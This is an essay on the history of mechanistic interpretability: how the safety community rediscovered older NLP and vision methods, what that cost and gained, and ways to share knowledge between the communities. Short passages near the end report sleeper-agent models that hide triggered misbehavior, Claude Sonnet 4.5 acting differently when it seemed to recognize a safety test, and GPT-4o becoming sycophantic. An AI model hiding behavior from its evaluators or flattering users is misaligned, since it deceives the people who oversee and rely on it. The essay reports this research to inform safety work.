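Many people learned mechanistic interpretability from tutorials whose account of language models begins in 2021 or 2022. Neel Nanda's reading list, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, openly favors recent work and doesn't always cite the paper that introduced an idea. This is a sensible way to prepare someone for current research, but a student can't rely on such a list to check whether an idea is new.

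Newcomers may also hear that they should spend a month at most on the basics, then learn by running experiments and go back to the literature when they notice a gap. Students who do this get practical experience quickly but are unlikely to notice that someone has already tried their idea under another name.

Reading lists can spread gaps in the literature, but they can't have caused the early ones, because the founders of mechanistic interpretability had been publishing for years before the lists existed. The lists better explain errors that spread later, such as the belief that activation patching began with the ROME paper.

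### How far back researchers cite

Perhaps researchers across the whole field forget older work quickly. Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023), in *Forgotten Knowledge*, examined about 71,500 NLP papers and found that 62% of the works they cited had appeared in the previous five years. The share of citations to work at least ten years old rose to about 30% in 2014, then fell to about 17.5% in 2021. They attributed the decline mainly to the rise of deep learning, followed by that of transformers.

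Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, compared the age of the work cited in NLP and in 20 broad fields, from history to engineering. NLP papers cited the most recent work, which was 9.4 years old on average, compared with 9.6 years in machine learning. Citation of older work had fallen from its peak by 12.8% in NLP and 5.5% in machine learning, compared with an average of 2.2% across the 20 fields.

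NLP researchers also increasingly cite their own field. In an earlier study, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, found that 5% of citations in NLP papers went to other NLP papers in 1980 and 40% in 2020. They measured the diversity of citations with the index

1 − Σ p²

where p is the share of citations that goes to each field. If all citations go to one field, the index is 0. If half go to computer science and half to linguistics, it is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. For NLP, the index fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022. The rise in self-citation is less alarming than it looks, because it only brought NLP up to the average for all fields.

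Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, argued that NLP isn't unusual in citing increasingly recent work. They analyzed about 300,000 preprints and found the same trend throughout AI. Between 2013 and 2022, the average age of cited work fell from 10.9 to 6.15 years in NLP and from 9.54 to 5.93 in computer vision, while it stayed roughly constant in the rest of computer science. They attributed the decline to the speed of AI research, in which new results quickly make old ones obsolete. The number of NLP papers in their data grew about 32-fold over the period.

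Wahle and colleagues disagreed that growth was the cause, because the decline remained after they adjusted for the number of papers. But their adjustment divides the average age by the logarithm of the number of papers, so the adjusted figure falls as a field grows even if the average age stays the same. With an average age of 10 years, the adjusted figure is 1.45 for 1,000 papers and 1.09 for 10,000. They also report that citation age in computer science tended to fall as the number of papers rose between 2010 and 2020 (a correlation of −0.54). Their data are therefore compatible with Nguyen and Eger's explanation.

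A tendency to overlook older work doesn't explain the citations in the safety papers, which included work from 1989, 1996 and 2013 but missed papers from 2019 to 2022. The researchers missed those papers more because they were in another field than because of their age. Age is a more plausible explanation for neuron labels and control experiments, where the gaps were six and seven years. Even there the evidence is indirect, because these studies measured academic papers and preprints, while safety researchers published much of their work on forums.

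### The quarrel of 2023 and 2024

Once mechanistic researchers began to publish at academic conferences, NLP researchers started to complain in public. Saphra and Wiegreffe collected several of their posts, including Yonatan Belinkov's criticism of *Representation Engineering*. Jacob Andreas, who had helped label neurons with logical formulas in 2020, joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Shauli Ravfogel, a developer of concept erasure, said that many claims in one post "were published in the past" and that the lack of acknowledgment was "not atypical". Michael Saxon complained that many people studying large language models didn't engage with ACL research, but he also criticized the preprint rules that he thought drove young researchers away from ACL.

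Mechanistic researchers had their own explanations of what made them different. Chris Olah said that when he started OpenAI's interpretability team, he used "mechanistic" to describe the team's goal of understanding how a network's weights correspond to algorithms. He thought the word had since come to cover other things as well. Nanda put less weight on method, writing in a 2022 guide that the field "feels distinct" from the rest of interpretability in its culture, research taste and ideas about what counts as knowledge. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, who belong to neither community, report that defenders of the mechanistic approach also believed their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave.

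The critics were right that safety researchers had often overlooked precedents for particular methods. But Olah's goal did lead to new results. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who side with the critics on most points, call the approach "crucial and novel" within computer vision. They also credit the work on induction heads with explaining how two attention heads work together, whereas earlier NLP studies had described heads one at a time. Nanda's appeal to culture accurately describes a social group, but it gives no way to tell whether a given paper is new.

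The quarrel led to some contact. The organizers of BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic researchers to a panel in 2023, where Nanda conceded that his community had tried to publish in academic venues, but not in those that specialized in NLP interpretability. Many NLP researchers also began to call their own work mechanistic. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka think the dispute became a productive dialogue and encouraged both sides to combine their methods, but Saphra and Wiegreffe warn that the shared name hides a division that still leads to duplicated research.

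### Rediscovery as a normal part of science

Little of this would have surprised the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who argued in a 1961 paper that most scientific discoveries are "multiples", which two or more people make independently. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 multiples, 179 of which had two discoverers. Merton thought that once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are interested in a problem, several are likely to solve it. He pointed out that others had already had this idea many times. He also considered disputes over priority normal, because science rewards people for being first.

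Interpretability has independent discoveries too. Ben Schmidt and Bolukbasi's group each found gender bias in word embeddings, and in 2018 vision and NLP researchers published control experiments with random networks within weeks of each other, apparently without knowing of each other's work. So a rediscovery doesn't by itself show that a community reads too little. But Merton's theory explains independent discoveries, and most of the revivals in the table weren't independent. It also doesn't excuse claiming to be first without looking for earlier work.

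Lee Sharkey, a coauthor of the first SAE report, offers a different explanation in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*. He uses Thomas Kuhn's idea of a paradigm, a set of concepts, methods and standards that researchers share until it fails to solve too many problems. In his view, mechanistic interpretability inherited almost all of its paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of mental processes using artificial networks. In 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were already looking for the images that most excited single brain cells. Neuroscientists also cool or destroy brain tissue, much as interpretability researchers switch off artificial neurons.

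Within this paradigm Sharkey sees smaller "waves". In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers only had to show that networks contain structure people can understand. Polysemantic neurons then caused a crisis. The second wave began in 2022 with the toy model of superposition and continued with SAEs. By 2025 it was also in crisis, as researchers struggled to define a feature and SAEs gave mixed results on practical tasks. Sharkey hopes a third wave will come from *parameter decomposition*, which splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into simple parts. He helped develop this method and admits it is not yet reliable enough to show that it solves these problems.

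In Sharkey's account, researchers take up an old method when their current one fails. Sparse coding had been available since 1996, but people who expected each neuron to have one meaning had little reason to use it. Sharkey calls the account subjective, and says that mechanistic interpretability could still count as pre-paradigmatic if one treats it as a branch of machine learning. The account's main weakness as history is that it leaves out most of NLP. It cites Yun's paper on a dictionary for BERT, which Olshausen co-wrote, as a precedent for SAEs, but omits the earlier dictionaries for word vectors that Yun's group built on.

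### Which explanation fits which case

Sharkey's account fits dictionary learning and superposition best. Safety researchers needed a way to deal with polysemantic neurons, and several of them knew enough neuroscience or mathematics to know where to look for one. They missed the research on word vectors because it appeared in separate venues and used different names. For concept vectors, separate venues and vision's central place in machine learning together best explain the rediscovery. The papers that safety researchers missed were recent, concerned similar models and appeared in places they seldom read.

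Activation patching needs the least explanation, since it reached safety researchers through people who knew its history. Causal scrubbing is the closest of these cases to one of Merton's multiples, because Redwood's researchers apparently arrived at a similar test independently while the Stanford group was developing its theory.

Safety researchers set feature visualization aside until they had a search method that worked on text, but they never forgot it. Forgetting is also a poor explanation in the case of neuron labels, since several members of OpenAI's team had worked on neurons before. They may have seen little reason to discuss image methods in a short announcement about a language model.

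Control experiments are the hardest case to explain. The founders of mechanistic interpretability knew that saliency maps had failed such tests, yet similar problems came up again with unsupervised probes and SAEs. One reason is that researchers sometimes have to adapt an old control before using it on a new method. Another may be that newcomers learned the latest methods without learning how older ones had gone wrong. Interest in the older methods can return once they prove useful. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple and boring but effective.

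## What the separation cost safety research, and what it gained

Critics of the safety community say that its distance from vision and NLP researchers led to duplicated work, repeated mistakes and too much effort on a few methods. Testing this claim requires asking what safety researchers would have done differently if they had known the earlier work. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the money or researcher time lost, so the best evidence comes from the dates and contents of particular papers.

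### Duplicated work

Repeating earlier work is wasteful only if the earlier result would have served just as well. Causal scrubbing is the strongest candidate for such waste. Redwood's researchers could have tested their explanations with interchange interventions, which the Stanford group had used since 2020, instead of developing a new test. But each test catches some false explanations that the other misses. Redwood would also have had to work out its explanations of induction heads and the parenthesis checker whichever test it used.

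In the other cases, knowing about the earlier research would have saved less work. In 2022, a researcher who knew of Yun's dictionary for BERT would have had more reason to expect sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to work on transformers, but would still have had to train one for each new model. Turner's group could have started from Subramani's sentiment vectors, but would still have had to test whether two short prompts were enough to make a useful vector.

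To explain a circuit, researchers first guess what procedure it carries out and then test the guess. In his 2023 post on the Alignment Forum, Stephen Casper argued that guessing the procedure is much like *program synthesis*, the automatic writing of programs that meet a specification, and that the reasons it is so hard for large problems can be found in that field's textbooks. Researchers who knew this might have spent less time explaining tiny networks by hand and more time automating the guesses. One reader found the connection possible but far from obvious, and thought that understanding small mechanisms could be useful in unpredictable ways. Casper also acknowledged that program synthesis methods hadn't scaled to many practical problems, so they probably wouldn't have given safety researchers a working alternative.

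### How long known problems lasted

Some of the repeated mistakes are easier to date. A delay starts when safety researchers begin using a method, because they have nothing to check before then, and ends when someone publishes the check or the fix.

| Problem | Earlier warning or precedent | Method in use from | Check or fix | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron's top examples suggest the wrong meaning | 2021 | 2023 | 2023 | a few months |
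| A truth probe finds some other property | 2018 | 2022 | 2023 | one year |
| The L1 penalty distorts SAEs | 2017 | 2022 | 2024 | a year and a half |
| Labels for SAE features score well on random networks | 2018 | 2023 | 2025 | a year and a half |
| Simple methods beat SAEs | 2018 | 2023 | 2025 | a year and a half |

These are upper limits, since the checks took time to design and run. The last three also overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total.

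Ignorance of earlier work explains only part of the delays. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues cited SPINE, which had abandoned the L1 penalty, but Anthropic's SAEs still used the penalty the following year, so not knowing about SPINE can explain at most ten months of delay. Linear probes were already well known in 2023, and the founders of mechanistic interpretability knew that some saliency maps looked much the same on random networks as on trained ones. For the most part, safety researchers were slow to apply checks they could have thought of themselves. This may be partly because they wanted SAEs to find unexpected features, which made comparisons on known concepts seem irrelevant.

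The late comparisons probably did the most practical harm. Google DeepMind cut back its basic research on SAEs after finding that they performed worse than linear probes. If its researchers had run that test in 2023, they might not have spent much of 2024 building larger and better SAEs. Some of that work would have been useful anyway, because AxBench, one of the studies that exposed the weakness, relied on Google DeepMind's public SAEs.

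Casper also warned that researchers who remove parts of a model until only a small circuit is left may end up with something that performs the task alone but has a different role in the full model. Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues had shown something similar in 2020, when they made a network with random weights perform a task just by removing the weights that hurt its performance. Later studies found circuits that failed on new inputs, which is compatible with Casper's warning but doesn't show that safety researchers would have avoided the problem by reading about network compression.

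### A few favored approaches

Casper thought the safety community concentrated on too few methods, such as circuits, causal scrubbing and probing. As evidence he cited *Toward Transparent AI*, his 2022 survey with Tilman Räuker and others, which covered more than 300 works. Only one of its 21 subsections was about circuits, and only four included a significant share of work by the safety community.

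The count shows that the community worked on a small part of the field, but not that this was a mistake. Each subsection counts once, whether it covers five papers or fifty, and a small community can't study 21 topics well. The narrow focus held back safety research if the neglected topics would have produced more, and there is some evidence that they would have. On the planted-flaw benchmark for image classifiers, several of the best tools came from research on adversarial attacks. For detecting known concepts in text, simple methods did better than the SAEs that many safety researchers had focused on.

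The community's interests have since broadened. Barez and colleagues describe six approaches to interpretability research as of 2026. Besides reverse engineering and practical safety work, these approaches include studying how a model's abilities form during training, training models to report on their own internals, and using AI agents to do the analysis. Their list isn't comparable to a list of survey subsections, so it can't show how much the concentration has fallen.

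Readers of Casper's post reported similar insularity in other parts of alignment research. One saw it in work on learning human values. Another said that the forum's understanding of causality went no further than Judea Pearl's 2008 textbook and left out most of the valuable recent work.

### Networks designed to be interpretable

Most safety researchers try to explain networks after training. An older approach is to build models that people can understand from the start. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* traces this approach from decision trees and linear models to newer designs such as concept bottleneck models, which must base their answers on concepts people have chosen. A bird classifier of this kind might first predict wing color and beak shape, then identify the species from those predictions alone.

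Casper found it odd that the safety community did so little work on designing or training networks to be easier to interpret. Researchers can nearly always combine this work with methods for analyzing a finished network, since it changes the model before or during training. He thought modular designs, pruning and some training penalties would be simple to add, and noted that researchers had rarely studied them alongside those methods.

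The neglect was never complete. Before turning to SAEs, Anthropic tried its own activation function, which makes neurons compete, and also tried models whose neurons rarely fire together. More recently, Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had led work on SAEs, and his colleagues have trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections to trace.

Safety researchers lost a real opportunity by neglecting models designed to be interpretable, but it may have been a small one. It would have been large only if an earlier effort had produced an interpretable language model good enough for people to use. Researchers outside the safety community had worked on such designs for years without producing one. Barez and colleagues note that deployed systems still use conventional designs, and doubt whether interpretable ones will lead to a complete understanding of a model.

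### Has any deployed safeguard suffered?

There is no documented case in which a safeguard failed because its developers didn't know earlier interpretability research. Until recently, few safeguards depended on interpretability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic after an update in 2025. People noticed the problem from the model's behavior, and OpenAI fixed it by improving the later stages of training and the model's instructions. As far as is publicly known, nobody found a responsible circuit or used the model's activations to detect the problem.

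The same mistakes could do more harm as developers start to rely on these methods. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that examines the 1,000 SAE features that look most relevant to malicious behavior, finds none that cause deception, and concludes that the model is safe. A feature with a harmless-looking label could still contribute to deception. The team would have done better to report which features it checked and how. A steering vector can also stop working on new kinds of input without any error message, so developers would need to keep testing it after release. Both dangers resemble problems NLP researchers had already documented, such as labels that hold for only one dataset and probes that respond to the wrong property.

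### What the newcomers contributed

Saphra and Wiegreffe criticize the safety community on many points but credit it with attracting interest and funding to interpretability. The gain was mainly new people and money, which the community could have brought in while reading more widely, though its separate identity may have helped. Olah had coined "mechanistic interpretability" to win over people whom saliency maps had disappointed, and the forums let newcomers publish quickly without going through an academic conference. Nobody has measured how many people would have joined without the new term and the forums.

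The companies also had the computing power to try old ideas at a new scale. OpenAI labeled every neuron in GPT-2 XL, and Anthropic extracted millions of features from a commercial model. This didn't require ignorance of earlier work, since Bricken and colleagues listed the earlier dictionaries for word vectors and BERT and still built their own.

The separation may also have allowed independent replication. If two groups reach the same result without knowing of each other, neither can have copied the other's mistake or adjusted its analysis to match. In 2018, vision researchers studying saliency maps and NLP researchers studying probes separately found that their methods could give convincing results on untrained networks, which made it less likely that the problem was peculiar to either method.

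Researchers can also improve an explanation when they know exactly what they are challenging. In an example described by Barez and colleagues, Bilal Chughtai's team proposed an explanation in 2023 of how small networks learn the operations of mathematical groups, such as combining two rotations into one. In 2024 Dashiell Stander's team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. A third team, led by Wilson Wu, then showed that both were incomplete and developed a broader explanation that covered both. Although each team had to study the same kind of network again, none of this work was wasted.

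### When less communication helps

Philosophers of science have studied whether researchers may do better as a group if they know less about one another's results. Kevin Zollman illustrates this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) with four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment and a new one. They already know how well the old treatment works, and using it teaches them nothing about the new one. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, and each uses the treatment that seems more promising.

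The new treatment is better, but the two researchers who try it both get misleading results. Each result had a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so it multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. The most confident researcher starts with odds of 0.66/0.34, or 1.94. If she sees only her own result, her odds fall to 1.29, a probability of 0.56, and she tries the new treatment again. If she also sees her colleague's result, her odds fall to 0.86, a probability of 0.46, and she gives up. The others give up too, and because nobody tests the new treatment again, nobody discovers the mistake. The probability that both researchers get misleading results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

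Zollman then simulated small groups over many rounds. In one arrangement, the researchers formed a ring and saw only their two neighbors' results. In another, everyone saw all the results. Researchers in the ring settled on the better treatment more often but took longer. He also tested every possible network of three to six researchers. Of the five most reliable networks with six members, four had so few links that removing any one would have split the group. The fastest networks had nearly every possible link.

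Sparse communication works because it keeps researchers disagreeing long enough to gather better evidence. In 2010 Zollman extended the model and found that strong initial opinions can have the same effect, since a few bad results don't change researchers' minds.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) reran the simulations under a wider range of conditions in their paper *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* Zollman's two options had success rates of 50% and 50.1%. In groups of ten, with 1,000 trials per researcher in each round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better option's success rate was 51%, and disappeared when it was 52.5% or higher.

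Larger groups also benefited less from the ring. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the ring was right 100% of the time and the fully connected network 99.12%, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average and the fully connected network took 20. The ring's advantage was greatest when there were few researchers, each round produced little data, and the options were hard to tell apart.

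Rosenstock and colleagues didn't rule out the effect in real communities and cited two experiments with human groups that gave some evidence for it. But they saw better ways to prevent a premature decision. Some researchers can keep testing an unpopular theory while knowing all the evidence against it, and a community can require more data before accepting or rejecting a theory.

### Do those conditions fit interpretability?

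More communication would have helped when the question was which method works best on a well-defined task, because one good experiment could have answered it for everyone. The 2025 comparisons between SAEs and simple baselines, for example, found large differences on some tasks, and researchers could test hundreds of concepts in a single study.

The conditions better fit broader questions, such as whether researchers can ever completely reverse engineer a large model. Progress is slow, few groups can afford the largest experiments, and early results can mislead. If the safety community had adopted the methods and doubts of NLP researchers in 2020, fewer people might have tried to recover algorithms from weights, and the account of induction heads might have come later. This is speculation, but it is the most plausible way the separation could have helped.

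The safety community and NLP researchers had few links to each other, which could preserve different approaches in the field as a whole. But safety researchers were closely connected among themselves through personal ties and the Alignment Forum. In Zollman's model, a small, densely connected group is most likely to settle on a wrong answer too soon, which gives some support to Casper's complaint that the safety community had concentrated on too few methods.

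Dictionary learning also gives little reason to avoid the older literature. A discouraging paper can make people give up on a good idea, but it doesn't always. Anthropic's researchers knew that SPINE had found the L1 penalty unsatisfactory for word vectors, and still trained larger SAEs with it. Rosenstock and colleagues recommend having researchers who are stubborn but informed in this way.

### Does interpretability make AI safer?

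The costs and benefits of separation matter less if interpretability contributes little to safety. Potts, who helped develop interchange interventions at Stanford, defends the field's record in improving models. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used their visualizations to find a better image classifier. Later, research on induction heads led to better *state-space models*, an alternative to transformers. Researchers also improved vision transformers after studying odd patterns in their activations. Potts also responds to doubts that neural networks can be understood at all. Biologists aren't discouraged from studying living things, and he thinks neural networks should be easier to study because people built them.

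This defense depends partly on a broad definition of interpretability. Potts includes informal analysis of how models learn and behave, such as the research that helped models handle longer texts by changing how they represent a word's position. Under that definition, almost any improvement that followed careful study would count as a success. His examples also concern performance, and he says he still has no success story for safety. He credits most gains in safety to behavioral tests, adjustments to training and sound software design. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on teams trying to make it misbehave, while investing in interpretability for when such tests start to fail.

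A month later, Anthropic provided a possible example of the missing success. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it seemed to recognize a safety test, which made the results hard to trust. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers found a steering vector that suppressed this awareness and then retested the model, without needing to know how it recognized a test. This improved an evaluation but didn't by itself make the model safer.

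In 2025, Neel Nanda and others at Google DeepMind described an approach they called *pragmatic interpretability*. They choose tasks that resemble the safety problems of future systems, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model, instead of trying to understand the whole model. They use whatever method works, even if it doesn't involve looking inside the model. Researchers working on sparse autoencoders had overlooked strong baselines, which is harder to do when prompting and other simple methods are allowed from the start.

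Supporters of *ambitious interpretability*, including Gao, reply that only a complete understanding could rule out hidden dangers. Barez and colleagues think this approach would work better on deceptive models but is much harder to apply to large ones. So far its results come mostly from small, controlled experiments.

Many interpretability researchers have assumed that understanding models makes them safer, an assumption that Barez and colleagues call "largely untested" in their 2026 survey. One of the better arguments for the assumption comes from sleeper agents, models that misbehave only when a trigger appears. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior, and training against attacks often taught the models to hide it better. MacDiarmid's probes could still detect when the trigger had worked. But a probe can't remove the behavior, and better training may make such triggers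 harder to plant.

Other approaches to safety have also had good results. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models still resisted learning dangerous skills after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. Filtering data on this scale is expensive, but so is some interpretability research. Training one kind of replacement network, used to trace circuits in a 9-billion-parameter model, can take thousands of GPU hours. Barez and colleagues recommend that anyone planning a large investment in interpretability first estimate how much it would improve safety compared with other uses of the same resources.

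## Ways to carry knowledge between the communities

Researchers have tried or proposed several ways to carry knowledge between vision, NLP and AI safety research. Most are recent, and nobody seems to have measured whether any of them prevents rediscovery. We can get some indirect evidence by asking whether one of them would have closed a known gap, such as the missing NLP papers in *Representation Engineering*.

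### Surveys written across communities

A survey can connect different names for the same thing, so that someone who looks up sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also finds the older work on dictionaries for word vectors. In *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), Räuker, Ho and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to survey several links between interpretability and neighboring subjects, including adversarial robustness, network compression and the human visual system.

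Later surveys had authors from more communities. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* brought together researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research with academics such as David Bau, who led Network Dissection, and Atticus Geiger, who helped develop interchange interventions. Barez wrote the November 2026 survey with colleagues including Yanai Elazar, who developed amnesic probing, and Hassan Sajjad, who worked on Dalvi's neuron ranking. The survey covers both methods, which safety researchers have often left out of their accounts of the field. It also comes with code notebooks that reproduce key findings, which should suit newcomers who learn mainly by running experiments.

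But a survey helps only people who use it, and *Representation Engineering* didn't cite Belinkov's 2022 survey of probing. Reading also takes time away from experiments, and the main text of the survey by Barez and colleagues is nearly 130 pages long. Few people need to read a whole survey, though. Someone about to train an SAE can read the pages on sparse coding and one or two of the papers cited there, which takes far less time than training a dictionary of millions of features.

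### Shared venues

The most direct cause of the separation was that the communities published in different places, and shared venues address this. They also give authors reviewers who know the older field. In 2023, Belinkov publicly invited mechanistic researchers to submit to NLP venues even if they disagreed with other approaches there. ACL's new preprint rules removed one obstacle the next year, but Saphra and Wiegreffe found that mechanistic researchers still preferred other venues.

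NLP researchers have been more willing to take part in mechanistic interpretability meetings than safety researchers have been to take part in NLP ones. The organizers of the 2024 mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML included Neel Nanda and Lawrence Chan, from the safety community, as well as Geiger and the NLP researcher Mor Geva. Long-standing NLP researchers often speak at such meetings. In 2025, NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, hosted a mechanistic interpretability workshop, and CVPR hosted one for vision.

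Activation patching is the best evidence that this kind of contact works, since Belinkov helped bring the method from NLP to safety researchers. A shared conference doesn't guarantee that knowledge will spread. NeurIPS has long accepted papers from all three communities, and they still overlooked one another's work.

Authors can post their work on a forum first and submit it to a conference later. Safety researchers can reasonably object that a conference may take months to accept a paper, but this way the work is public the same day. Informal review can also be quick, though the choice of reviewer matters. The reader who found gaps in the references of Cunningham's SAE paper didn't mention the work on word vectors. A team could send a draft to one person from the older field and ask only whether the method looks familiar.

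### Benchmarks for old and new methods

Researchers can use a shared benchmark to test methods from different communities on the same tasks. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its developers included Belinkov, Bau and Wiegreffe, and organizations that support AI safety research provided some of the funding.

The first track tests methods for finding circuits. Each method ranks the connections in a model by importance. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked connections, replaces the other activations with their values on a different input, and calculates

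f = (m circuit − m empty) / (m model − m empty)

where *m* is again the difference between the scores for two competing answers, and "empty" means that every component has been replaced. If *m* is 3 for the full model, −3 for the empty circuit and 2.4 for the chosen circuit, then f is 5.4/6, or 0.9. Mueller and colleagues repeat this for circuits of different sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. One of their two scores is the area between the resulting curve and the line f = 1, so a score of 0 is perfect.

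Attribution patching with integrated gradients, which combines ideas from NLP, safety and saliency research, did best overall. On the task about Mary and John, it scored 0.03 on GPT-2, where lower is better and random circuits scored 0.75. Exact activation patching did slightly better on GPT-2, at 0.02, but scored 0.49 on Qwen 2.5, possibly because it is so slow that the researchers had to use fewer examples.

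The second track tests whether a method can find the part of a vector that represents a variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. It checks this with interchange interventions. The table gives the share of these interventions that had the predicted result in Gemma 2 2B, averaged over layers.

| What the researchers swapped | Position of the right answer | Continent of a city |
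|---|---|---|
| Directions learned for the variable | 77% | 75% |
| Selected neurons | 63% | 66% |
| Selected SAE features | 51% | 64% |
| The whole vector | 44% | 48% |

The learned directions come from distributed alignment search, developed by Geiger and others. Its lead is unsurprising because it trains the directions on the same kind of intervention that the benchmark scores. The more useful result is that SAE features did no better than plain neurons when the researchers selected both with the same supervised procedure.

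BlackboxNLP then used the benchmark for its 2025 shared task, giving entrants both a common test and a common venue. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants found better circuits by combining methods and by filtering out components with unstable effects. Nonlinear methods substantially improved results on the second track.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures, including how well a single feature identifies a concept and whether removing a few features eliminates an unwanted correlation. Its main finding was that better reconstruction doesn't reliably make an SAE more useful. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of detail, reconstructed activations slightly worse than some other designs but did best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity.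 SAEBench mainly ranks SAEs against one another, so a reader who looks only at the rankings could miss that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of its tasks.

Benchmarks can also narrow a field by rewarding methods that fit a few familiar tasks. Mueller and colleagues tried to limit this by choosing two heavily studied tasks and two that had barely been studied. Benchmark scores can also be unreliable, which is a worse problem. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), David Chanin, one of SAEBench's developers, audited six of its evaluations and found that scores on two of them could fall as an SAE was trained, as if an untrained SAE were better. He recommended dropping both.

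Chanin also compared four very similar SAE designs. Only seven of 34 measures could distinguish them with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction, although SAEBench was meant to test more than that. The most reliable of the other evaluations came from Kantamneni's probing study and used 113 datasets, whereas SAEBench's original probing test used five. Linear probing, a much older method, was therefore one of the better ways to evaluate SAEs.

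### Software for both vision and language

Vision and language researchers used to study different kinds of network, so trying the other community's method often meant rewriting it. Transformers have made sharing methods easier, but many tools are still built for one field. According to *Interpreto* (2025), which introduces a library for explaining transformers, Inseq and Ferret are for language, while Xplique puts more emphasis on vision. LIME and SHAP, two older tools that explain a prediction from a model's inputs, work on both.

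*Prisma* (2025) presents a toolkit for image and video models. Its developers copied the naming conventions of TransformerLens, a library that Nanda and Joseph Bloom released for language models in 2022. Someone who has used TransformerLens to save or change activations can therefore do the same in a vision transformer with similar code. The toolkit supports more than 75 models and can also train SAEs. *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (Sheta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for models that take both images and text. It extracts activations from any layer of 16 such models and over 30 variants through a single interface.

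These tools show that shared software is feasible, but using it doesn't necessarily make people aware of earlier research. A student can run activation patching with one line of code and still believe that it began with ROME. Developers could name a method's origin in the documentation. They could also include a control with random weights as a standard option, so that users could run it without knowing the older literature.

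### A catalogue of findings

In *The Case for Model Science*, Biecek, Longo and colleagues (2026) propose a public catalogue of what researchers have learned about individual models. In their experience, people who study vision models often don't know who is doing the most similar work on language models. Findings are also scattered across papers, blog posts and internal documents, so a team that discovers a flaw in one model has no established way to tell people who work on related ones.

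One proposal starts with a site like Wikipedia in which each entry records one finding about one version of a model, such as a bias or a circuit. Entries would use a shared vocabulary and link to the data or code needed to reproduce the result. A nonprofit consortium would run the site, check contributions and coordinate the disclosure of dangerous flaws. Neuronpedia, an open platform for SAE features, already provides part of this. The main precedent is MITRE ATT&CK, a cybersecurity resource that organizes thousands of attackers' techniques and has become an industry standard.

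Security teams can use a list of attacks immediately, but interpretability researchers may have less reason to maintain a catalogue of findings. Biecek and colleagues acknowledge that such a catalogue would quickly lose value without long-term funding. They also discuss the objection that bringing specialized communities together too early could dilute their expertise, and reply that the Society for Neuroscience gave specialists a place to learn from one another without abolishing their specialties.

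The proposed catalogue would do little to catch rediscovered methods, because its entries describe models. It would also need entries for methods, each recording the method's inputs, computations, outputs and all its names. An entry for difference-in-means steering could then list Upchurch's 2017 work on images beside Turner's work on text.

### Rules for reporting new methods

Reviewers, workshop organizers and training programs such as MATS could ask anyone presenting a new method to name the closest earlier one, include it as a baseline, and repeat the analysis on a network with random weights. The comparison with the earlier method should focus on procedure. For steering vectors, an author might write, "We add a difference of means to a language model's activations while it writes, as Upchurch and colleagues did with an image classifier's activations."

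Citing the earlier method would mostly correct the history and might not change what researchers do. Anthropic's team cited SPINE and still used the L1 penalty. Requiring papers to compare new methods with a baseline would probably achieve more, because the first SAE papers would then have had to include a comparison like AxBench's. The baseline needs as much care as the new method, since a weak one made SAE probes look better than they were in one of Kantamneni's comparisons.

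The random-network control would have exposed the problem with SAE label scores sooner. Running it on 100 random copies of a large model would take too much compute for many teams, but even one copy can reveal a large problem. Some methods need a different control. Mueller and colleagues used random circuits, and *Representation Engineering* used a vector with its entries shuffled.

No study shows how well authors would follow such rules, and forum posts have no reviewers to enforce them. But Mosbach and colleagues found some demand for common standards in a 2024 survey of 138 NLP researchers and practitioners. Respondents named standardized and robust methods among the main things missing from interpretability research.

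### Literature search by AI

A keyword search can miss a method that was published under another name, but a language model can compare descriptions of what two methods do. The best-documented tests of AI literature search come from mathematics. In October 2025, Thomas Bloom's online index of problems posed by Paul Erdős listed 685 of 1,105 as open, although some had published solutions that few people remembered. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report using the model to find published solutions to ten problems that the index hadn't marked as solved, and partial progress on ten others.

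Later searches had similar results. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, describes how Feng and colleagues used AI to examine 700 problems listed as open. They resolved 13, eight of which already had solutions in the literature. The other five solutions seemed to be new, although *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) counts only four new solutions. By June 2026, a community wiki had recorded AI-assisted literature searches for 77 Erdős problems.

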